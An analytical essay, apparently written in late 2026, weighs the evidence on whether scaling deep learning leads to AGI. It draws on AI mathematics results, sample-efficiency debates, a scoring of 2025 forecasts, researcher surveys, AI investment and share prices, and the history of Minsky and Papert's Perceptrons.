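In July 2025, just after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that the obstacles, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, might soon be overcome, and the proof came sixteen months later.

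The results were modest at the time of Litt's comment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by late May 2025 mathematicians had tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses LLMs to write and improve programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of these results.

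The achievements of 2026 are much larger, and the amount people contributed to them varied widely. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs.

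The AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took more human direction. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found one in September. The work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for years. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using LLMs on the same programme. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster said he did not know how OpenAI's team had reconstructed the details of their approach so quickly. The dispute over credit makes it hard to judge how much the agents found on their own.

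The Riemann hypothesis falls between these cases. Alpöge guided the approach for months, but said Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

Mathematicians who are unimpressed by AI mostly accept its proofs but deny that proving things is the hard part of mathematics. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls a theorem whose statement and proof were both straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said after an announcement of new AI results that mathematics remained unsolved and that the company's model Astra was not building new branches of it. But Baker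 (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI to change mathematical research in "a seismic and irreversible way" and thinks colleagues who deny this will soon look naive.

In the autumn of 2026, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, turned this complaint into an argument about AGI. Ruthenis holds that deep learning still generalises badly and needs far more data than people do, that what it learns stays as close to a lookup table as the data allow, and that all AI-generated mathematics so far is "conceptually stale". Ruthenis therefore doubted that present methods, even with AI speeding up the research, would soon produce something able to take over the world.

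A sympathetic reader suggested a way to recognise staleness. When a great mathematician does original work, everyone else spends weeks or months confused, building the new knowledge and concepts they need to follow it. By contrast, experts with the right background have understood the LLM proofs at once. But the reader wasn't sure that a dangerous AI would need new concepts, since LLMs have absorbed almost everything that people have worked out.

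Other replies went further. One reader recalled mathematicians finding small conceptual insights in AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, but gave no example. Another argued that a large idea may be only a long chain of small ones. On this view, LLMs find the small ones quickly, and progress is slow mainly because those ideas enter a model's weights only when developers train a new version. If so, quicker retraining would turn many small steps into large ones. A third asked whether a model that knew nothing of the transformer could have invented it. Ruthenis, a skeptic, thought LLMs could ultimately make a jump that large. This concedes much of what Anthropic claims, because the transformer is the favourite example of the kind of idea that AI research might still need.

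The complaint about staleness is probably fair for most of the 722 manuscripts, but it is too early to tell whether it applies to the Riemann proof. The first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read for ideas. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since confirmed a version of 76,000 lines. If number theorists find new concepts in it, Ruthenis's objection will lose its strongest support.

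### Learning from fewer examples

Dwarkesh Patel has put the gap in sample efficiency between models and people at a million-fold. LeCun's estimate that an LLM's training text would take 170,000 years to read, at eight hours a day, allows a rough check. Someone who read at that rate for 17 years would cover a ten-thousandth of the text. Nobody reads that much, so the real gap is larger, and a million-fold is plausible for text alone. The comparison leaves out everything people learn from seeing and doing.

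Reinforcement learning is wasteful in another way. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts it with pre-training, where every token of text gives the model something to learn from. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and then find out only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the most it can learn from the result, measured in bits, is

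−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The outcome of a pass-or-fail attempt carries one bit of information when a model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. This explains why reinforcement learning became useful only once pre-trained models could succeed fairly often.

Richer feedback can avoid much of this waste. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's blog noted that AlphaGo learned to imitate a stronger version of itself, which had searched further ahead, and so received hundreds of bits of information per attempt. Most work has no equally easy way to produce a better version of one's own answer, so it isn't clear how widely the method could be used.

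Some defenders of LLMs accept Patel's figure and say it doesn't matter. oneill c, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Developers train a model once, and every copy benefits. On this view, the relevant measure is how much of a new task a trained model needs to see. The best measured comparison of that kind comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level.

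Those games are small and closed, whereas driving is an ordinary skill in an open world. Waymo has published data suggesting that its cars crash less often than human drivers. A critic replied in 2025 that a parked car is perfectly safe too, and that Waymo chooses where its cars operate and has staff who can help remotely. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, said in autumn 2025 that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". An inefficient learner can evidently do a useful job if people narrow the job first, but AGI by definition has to manage without that help.

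### Work that no computer can check

The case for scaling depends on reinforcement learning helping with more than mathematics and code that can be tested. Anthropic's most relevant figure is that in May 2026 Claude finished 76 percent of its engineers' most open-ended tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. In about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

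These long, real tasks are strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only do well on exams. But open-ended tasks can still have checkable results. Once Claude had found the faulty setting, for example, a fix could be tested by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. A second Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded, and it may miss the same errors as the first.

Anthropic came closer to testing judgement with a study of 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5 51 percent of the time and those of Mythos Preview, a model from five months later, 64 percent of the time. With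 so few cases, each figure could be eight or nine points off by chance, but the improvement is probably real. Because the study included only moments when the researcher was known to have made a mistake, the 64 percent figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher on an ordinary day.

Ruthenis's critics also pointed out that successive Claude models have got better at the video game Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Ruthenis replied that the skills probably came from other practice environments, and that progress in the game is hard to undo, which keeps a player from drifting off course. Another reader added that the internet is full of walkthroughs. Ruthenis thinks the hard tasks are those where the worker has to invent a way to divide up the job and notice when the whole plan is going wrong. Nobody has yet properly measured how LLMs perform on such tasks,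 and DeepMind's staff still do them themselves.

### Scoring two forecasts from March 2025

Ruthenis made a series of predictions in *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from March 2025. Few skeptics have been so specific, and readers can check the view against twenty-one months of events.

| Prediction | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to GPT-6 bring subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | Task lengths rose from 1.5 hours to at least 16 | Wrong |
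| Reinforcement learning won't generalise far beyond easily checked work | Large gains on open-ended engineering, little good evidence elsewhere | Unsettled |
| Longer chains of reasoning won't lead to mathematics being solved | Proofs of several famous conjectures, no new branches | Mostly wrong |
| LLMs solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data, and close neighbours of these | Proofs of theorems that nobody had proved | Wrong as stated |
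| Agents go astray on long, complex tasks, and scaling helps little | Thousands of agents worked together on Navier–Stokes | Wrong |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Lean confirmed many of the proofs | Wrong |
| Claims of tenfold productivity for programmers are greatly overstated | Anthropic's staff estimate fourfold, and Anthropic thinks that too high | Right so far |
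| LLMs raise productivity mostly as tools in people's hands | People edit 88 percent of DeepMind's code changes | Right so far, less so at Anthropic |
| Companies that lay off staff in favour of AI will fail | No date given | Open |
| No AGI from the present approach; a different one arrives, probably in the 2030s | | Open |

Three of these scores need some defence. Ruthenis was writing about raw size when predicting GPT-6, and imagined models a thousand or ten thousand times larger. Much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning instead, so the claim that size alone brings little hasn't really been tested. One could defend the claim about training data by saying that every step of a new proof resembles something in the data, but this would be as true of most human proofs. Ruthenis was half right about how AI discoveries would come about, since people selected the problems for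 AlphaEvolve and supplied the programme behind the Navier–Stokes result.

Two predictions in the post can't be scored. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, but added that "maybe it won't be beaten for years". Ruthenis also declined to say when the boom in LLMs would end, because the companies had money and real products and sincerely believed their own publicity.

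The post allows one exception to its predictions. Ruthenis wrote that if mathematics were solved, the consequences would be hard to estimate and "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Mathematics hasn't been solved by Noam Brown's standard, but it nearly has by the standard of anyone who in March 2025 thought of the Riemann hypothesis as the subject's highest goal. The reasonable conclusion is that the exception partly applies, and that the open predictions at the bottom of the table deserve less confidence than Ruthenis gave them. Ruthenis has since softened the post's position somewhat, and in the autumn of 2026 described having wide error bars rather than very long timelines.

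In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast with equal confidence that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and "essentially all" of it in twelve. Neither happened. When people pointed this out in the autumn of 2025, Amodei replied that the 90 percent figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Yet Anthropic's figure for May 2026, eight months after the deadline, was only "more than 80 percent", and the company first reported a share above 90 percent for September 2026, in a securities filing. Outside such companies, the forecast was much further off. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, Claude Code accounted for 4.5 percent of public contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure leaves out other AI tools and private projects, but including them could not plausibly raise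 it to 90 percent.

Amodei's forecast was thus about a year early for Anthropic, an unusually favourable case, and far more than a year early for the world. Still, he was wrong about the speed of a change that did come, whereas Ruthenis expected most of the change not to come. Allowing three times as long would have made Amodei's forecast fairly accurate for Anthropic, but no similar adjustment would correct the failed predictions in the table.

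### Tests that could decide the matter

Both sides have explained away so many results that a better test would have to be one whose meaning they agreed on beforehand. Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity (*'It's Soon'*, Free Press Journal, 2026). Success would be very hard to dismiss as recombination, but failure would prove much less, because there is far less text from before 1911 than LLMs now train on, and the model might fail because it was a poor model. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, though nobody denies that they were generally intelligent.

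One of Ruthenis's readers suggested testing whether a model could learn general relativity from a textbook well enough to do research, as graduate students do every year. Developers would remove everything about the subject from the model's training data, but otherwise make the model as large and well trained as they liked. They would then give it one textbook, let it use the book in any way, and set it research tasks that a competent graduate assistant could handle. This resembles Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra, but it is fairer to the model, which could write itself exercises, practise on them and even retrain its weights. If a very large model failed, the skeptics' complaints about sample efficiency and continual learning would both look correct, while success would seriously undermine them. The test would be hard to run, because references to curved space-time turn up in novels,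 films and engineering manuals, and failing to remove them all would spoil the result.

Researchers could also turn the question about the transformer into a test. A model trained on text up to early 2017 would know everything that the transformer's inventors knew, and it would learn from far more writing than existed in 1911. Researchers could give it computers and ask for a better design for language models. They could judge the answer by measuring whether the design lowers the loss, without a panel of experts. Of the three tests, this one bears most directly on Anthropic's argument, because it would show whether an LLM can find the kind of idea that LLMs may still need. Researchers would also have to run it many times to learn how often the model succeeds and at what cost. Only a handful of companies could afford that, and they would have no customers for a model that knows nothing after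 2017.

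## How far researchers and investors have turned against deep learning

Without results from such tests, the best signs of whether the field is losing faith in deep learning are surveys of researchers and investors' spending. Most researchers who answer surveys doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI, but investors put most of their money into deep learning, even when they fund people who have given up on LLMs.

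### What three quarters of the respondents doubted

The figure that skeptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) sent its whole community a long questionnaire, and 475 people replied. Of them, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (summarised in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

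The survey question is about scaling, so someone who expects AGI to need one more invention of any kind could answer "unlikely". Demis Hassabis, who puts half of DeepMind's effort into scaling, could honestly have given that answer. "Current AI approaches" is also vague. Some respondents may have been thinking of LLMs, some of deep learning, and some of everything the field now does. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 percent doubted scaling up LLMs would lead to AGI, but the question doesn't mention LLMs.

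"Unlikely" could also mean a 5 percent or a 35 percent chance. A company that gave scaling a 30 percent chance could sensibly spend $300 billion on it if it expected AGI to be worth more than $1 trillion. A researcher can therefore doubt that scaling will work and still think it worth trying.

It is also unclear how many people the 76 percent describes, because respondents chose which parts of the questionnaire to answer. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 percent those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent those on AI with a body, such as robots. AAAI warned that this last group was self-selected. The result on scaling probably also comes from those who chose to answer the questions about AGI, not from all 475 respondents.

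Two thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and only 19 percent worked in corporate research, which matters because the two groups disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews about whether AI will eventually do AI research itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this through small improvements. Academics were more divided, and several named obstacles they thought only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-changing ideas.

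O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than people one step removed, and they advise distrusting anyone with a financial stake in the answer. Company researchers are unusually close to the technology and unusually confident about it. They may deserve more trust because they see models that nobody outside can use, but their financial stake may explain some of their confidence. Academics aren't neutral either, since few universities can afford to scale anything, and academics would be in more demand if the field needed new ideas.

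### The question about symbolic AI

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that, in another part of the same questionnaire, the "vast majority" of the AAAI members surveyed thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most wanted symbolic AI to play a large part. IBM's *Beyond big models* likewise reports that most of the researchers think deep learning alone is not enough. IBM has an interest in this finding, because it is backing neurosymbolic methods as a path to AGI, and Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study as the society's president, works there.

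The survey asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half, including 24.8 percent who said at least three quarters. The other 38.2 percent said a quarter or less. These are shares of the 55 percent of respondents who chose the questions on reasoning, about 261 people, so the 61.8 percent is about 161 people, or a third of the whole sample. Most of the 261 said reasoning was relevant to their own research, and people who work on automated reasoning may well favor symbolic methods more than their colleagues do.

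It's also hard to know what half of a system means. By lines of code, Claude Code is already almost entirely conventional software, yet most of its thinking happens in the LLM. The answers do show that many of these researchers want a combination, since nearly 77 percent rated integrating learning with reasoning as very important. That supports Gary Marcus's position, and it is very different from wanting to abandon neural networks.

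### Surveys from 2026

The closest thing to a repeat was an online survey of 103 authors of AI papers, which the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be.

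It would be a mistake to read the drop from 76 to 52.4 percent as a recovery of faith. A "fundamental breakthrough" is a much larger requirement than something besides scaling, so fewer people would agree that AGI needs one even if nobody had changed their mind. The sample is also tiny. Even if Cybernews had drawn the respondents at random, the margin of error for a share p among n people would be

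1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which for 52.4 percent of 103 people is nearly 10 points either way. The result can't show whether a majority of researchers hold this view.

In its survey, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. By that definition, 22.3 percent of respondents thought AGI already existed, but only 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough. At least three people therefore believed that AGI had arrived but not that the methods behind it were sufficient, so some respondents evidently answered quickly or used the words loosely.

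A further 24.3 percent expected AGI within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. Including those who thought it had already arrived, the total was 66 percent, or 68 people. Since 54 people thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 must have held both views, doubting the method but not expecting a long wait. About 64 percent of the group found it at least somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

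Larger surveys ask when AGI will come and not how. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeated one since 2016, and in September 2026 it published the answers it had collected in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and after removing people invited by mistake it had 1,580 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which they thought "high-level machine intelligence", able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, had an even chance of existing:

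| Year of survey | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The forecast dates moved nearer, though they would probably have moved further away if researchers had been losing confidence in deep learning. The date for automating every occupation also moved nearer, from 2116 in the 2023 survey to 2098. But this is only indirect evidence, since a researcher might expect something else to replace deep learning before 2042. The sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

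A more recent panel was more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of accurate forecasts. Both groups answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

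### Which claim each survey supports

The table compares these surveys with the four claims that people call doubt about deep learning: that LLMs need additions, that they are the wrong kind of network, that neural networks must be combined with non-neural systems, and that deep learning has no part in AGI.

| Survey | What it measured | Main result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, on AGI | Chance that scaling current approaches is enough | 76% unlikely or very unlikely | Fits all four |
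| AAAI, on reasoning | Least share of symbolic methods needed | 61.8% say half or more | Non-neural partner |
| Cybernews, in Playtech.ro | Need for a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% | Fits all but the mildest |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Date of high-level machine intelligence | 2042 | None directly |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Date of AI better than most professionals | 2050 | None directly |

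None of them separately supports the radical claim that deep learning has no part in AGI. The 24.8 percent who wanted at least three quarters of a reasoning system to be symbolic come closest, but that is about 65 people, and most of them presumably wanted a neural network for the rest.

Sarma and colleagues write that people who expect present methods to fall short hold a wide range of views but share the belief that scaling alone can't overcome the limits. They single out an especially strong version of this view, which holds that present systems also can't invent the designs that would replace them. This doubt would do the most damage to Anthropic's argument, but none of these surveys measured it. Someone who told AAAI that scaling was unlikely to be enough might still expect LLMs to find what is missing.

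Statements by public figures who doubt LLMs need to be read with the same care. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* relies on a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that there is probably a new architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs, an older type of neural network for handling text. Altman was predicting another deep learning design, and he advised his listeners to use AI to help find it. Marcus also lists Musk's admission that his AI company was "not built right" and Zuckerberg's delay of a model. Companies have such trouble for many reasons, so we can't infer much about scaling from either case.

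The computer scientist Cal Newport is a clearer skeptic. In September 2026, after Anthropic employees had warned that AI might kill billions of people, he replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough. But he praised the AI that wins at games, predicts protein shapes and drives cars because he thinks it has very little to do with LLMs, though all three uses rely on deep learning.

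### Where the money goes

Investors have long favoured the present approach. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* reports that LLMs and similar systems took nearly half of all AI funding in 2023, and according to Live Science generative AI companies raised $56 billion in venture capital in 2024. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend far more from their own resources. Sarma and colleagues put their spending at $300 billion a year, though not all the hardware it buys will run LLMs.

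Some well-known researchers have left to work on alternatives to LLMs. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, most of the startups that hope to replace LLMs are working on world models or reinforcement learning, and at least one is keeping its approach secret. The headline puts the bets in the billions. If they totaled $10 billion, the four big companies would spend that much in about twelve days.

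The startups also mostly build neural networks. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing his JEPA design. While he was at Meta, an early version, V-JEPA 2, let a robot move unfamiliar objects on command. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". David Silver, who left DeepMind to start a company, is betting on reinforcement learning. Chollet's company, Ndea, is furthest from the mainstream because it relies on program synthesis, but even there a neural network would guide the search for programs.

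Most of the money moving away from LLMs has gone to other kinds of deep learning. The large companies are also hedging. At the start of 2025 DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world", so if world models succeed, investors might not even have to switch companies. According to the publication Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and LLMs may reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

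Investors don't need AGI to make a profit, however, and the evidence on whether they will make one is mixed. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) is a Korean summary of the annual report by Nathan Benaich of the venture firm Air Street Capital. It puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, projected from their latest sales, at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late summer. Axios then reported in October that OpenAI's figure was $20 billion lower than earlier reports had claimed, so the total may have been nearer $85 billion. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, which compounds to 92 percent a year. Cheaper use attracts customers, but a company must then sell about twelve times as much each year to earn the same amount from a given level of performance.

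Benaich ends a list of nine predictions for 2027 with "AGI 2027". A month later, a Stanford panel was much less optimistic. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes its verdict that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Neither document rejects deep learning, and their difference in outlook may be partly because Benaich invests in AI companies and Stanford's study is meant to take a hundred-year view.

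### Why so many researchers work on one method

Even if most researchers doubt that scaling is enough, many of them keep working on the same systems, partly because most aren't trying to build AGI. When AAAI made its respondents choose, 77 percent put AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. A scientist who wants to find tumours in scans has good reason to use deep learning, whether or not it can lead to general intelligence.

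Economic forces can also narrow the range of methods in AI, and OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* identifies two. The first is economies of scale, which make a technology more attractive the more people use it. Every new user of deep learning adds to the demand for its chips, the stock of free software and the number of people who can answer questions about it. This makes deep learning easier for the next newcomer to use than any rival method, so a rival could be better in principle and still never catch up.

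The second process is a collective choice problem. Suppose a doctoral student has a 90 percent chance of publishable results with the usual method and a 10 percent chance with an untried one. Success with the untried method would be worth a hundred times as much to the field, so the field would gain if some students took the risk, since a 10 percent chance of that success is worth ten ordinary successes on average. But each student needs a thesis, and the benefits of success would go mostly to other people, so each sensibly picks the usual method. Companies add to the pressure because AI research needs hardware that they have and most universities lack, as AAAI observes.

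Chollet complained in 2024 that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He intended the ARC competition, which offered more than $1 million in prizes that year, partly to broaden the field. But the later winners also built on neural networks, so the money he had set aside ended up rewarding people who used deep learning well. They more likely chose it because it was the strongest tool available than out of inertia.

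Interest in hybrids has grown, and Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has charted a surge in papers on neurosymbolic AI since about 2021, according to Scientific American. Part of the appeal is that hybrids can learn from less data. Jiayuan Mao, who builds such systems for robots, says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy on questions about how objects in a picture relate to each other, while a system with symbolic reasoning added needs only a tenth as many and still reaches 92 percent with a hundredth. Papers on nearly everything in AI have multiplied in the same years, so the neurosymbolic share of all AI research would be a better measure of how concentrated the field is, but the surge doesn't reveal that share. The surge also isn't a move away from neural networks, because every one of these systems contains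 one.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted toward technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. American savers were unusually exposed to the fall. Constantin reports that the chip maker Nvidia alone had accounted for more than 15 percent of the gains in US shares in 2025.

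Reuters attributed the fall on 5 November to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, what they would earn from it, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. It didn't cite doubts about deep learning as a route to AGI. The Stanford panel's remarks about the limits of scaling can't have set off the fall, because the press didn't cover them until five days later.

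Worry about earnings is close to doubt about the method, because an investor who was sure that LLMs would soon do most office work would have less reason to worry about returns. But many investors could believe that LLMs work well and still expect competition to push prices down until nobody makes much money from them.

The large falls in chip makers' shares don't show whether investors have turned against deep learning either. These shares should fall most if investors decide that scaling is futile, but also if lenders refuse to finance data centres that everybody thinks useful. Only some doubts about deep learning would hurt chip makers. World models and reinforcement learning run on the same chips as LLMs, so investors could give up on LLMs and keep their Nvidia shares. Steven Byrnes's version of AGI, which he guesses could be trained on one gaming GPU, would be much worse for chip makers.

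Some of the political pressure on AI companies comes from people who fear the technology will become too capable. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Rules written in response to such fears could cut spending on deep learning, just as a loss of confidence in the technology could.

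Share prices also seem to have responded little to the scientific evidence. In the weeks after 5 November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best piece of evidence for deep learning so far. On 4 December, after another bad day, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua, about half a percent below its level after the November fall.

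## What happened when the field turned against neural networks before

Researchers and investors still back deep learning, but AI researchers gave up on neural networks, the family it belongs to, in the 1960s and changed their minds about twenty years later. Most of them had already stopped working on neural networks when *Perceptrons*, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, came out in 1969, but the popular account blames the book. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), for example, says it "caused most people to give up on neural nets entirely". The book's mathematics is sound, but it covers much less than readers assumed.

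### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In its simplest form it is a single artificial neuron. Given two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t.

Suppose somebody wants it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Each possible pair of inputs puts a condition on the weights:

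| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t can't be negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. The last condition rules this out, so there are no suitable weights for training to find.

An extra layer solves the XOR problem. One neuron fires if either input is on, another fires only if both are, and an output neuron subtracts the second signal from the first. *The perceptron controversy*, a LessWrong post, describes how its writer designed such a network within minutes of first hearing the story. Researchers in the 1960s knew this solution too, so XOR alone would hardly have worried them.

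Minsky and Papert's actual theorem was much stronger. It covered perceptrons with a layer of fixed detectors between the picture and the trainable neuron, each detector looking at some of the picture's points. They asked how many points a detector must see for the perceptron to compute parity, which means telling whether the number of lit points is odd. (XOR is parity with two points.) The proof runs roughly as follows:

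1. Suppose that a perceptron computes parity for n points, and that no detector looks at more than k of them.
2. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are lit, so a perceptron with shuffled detectors also computes parity. Average the sums that all the shuffled versions calculate. The average still gives the right answers, but it now depends only on m, the number of lit points.
3. This average is a polynomial in m of degree k or less.
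4. It must be above the threshold whenever m is odd and not above it whenever m is even. It therefore crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

So at least one detector has to look at the entire picture, which defeats the purpose of combining many small observations. Minsky and Papert found a similar problem with detecting connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. An ordinary computer program can easily do both tasks by working through the points one by one.

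All of this concerned networks with a single layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with several layers, and allowed that somebody might yet find a good way to train them. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that no enthusiast would consider the machine they had analysed a typical perceptron. Most readers still took the book as a case against neural networks in general. Minsky was happy with this reading in 1981, when he said the book had "put a stop to" the thousands of papers on perceptrons. By 1988, when networks were popular again, Papert was stressing how much of the book was favourable to perceptrons, and in *One AI or Many?* he treated the standard history as a kind of fairy tale.

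### Whether the book caused the turn

Olazaran (1991) drew on interviews with many of the people involved for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, and found that the field was in crisis by 1965 or 1966. Two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was applying its learning method to antennas and telephone systems instead. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) lost the funding for its neural network machine, Minos, in 1966 and turned to robots. Only Rosenblatt carried on, with a room-sized perceptron called Tobermory that he wanted to see, hear and speak.

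Well before 1969, Rosenblatt had also failed to raise the money he needed, according to Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which was Rosenblatt's main backer. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. But Rosenblatt didn't promise the practical results that attracted such sums. A law passed around the time of the book's publication then limited the Pentagon to funding research with a direct military use, and a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt's grants "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

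Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the rise of symbolic AI produced the accepted reading of *Perceptrons*. The dates fit this well. But Minsky and Papert may still be partly responsible, because researchers knew many of their arguments by the mid-1960s and could have left neural network research as a result.

However, Olazaran's thesis goes too far in claiming that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically superior to the other side's case. It follows a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as the result of a scientific dispute, and therefore not as its cause. This is an assumption of the method, and the interviews can't confirm it. Olazaran's own account makes clear that nobody in the 1960s could reliably train a network with several layers, which was a good reason for a funder to hesitate.

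### Where the money and the researchers went

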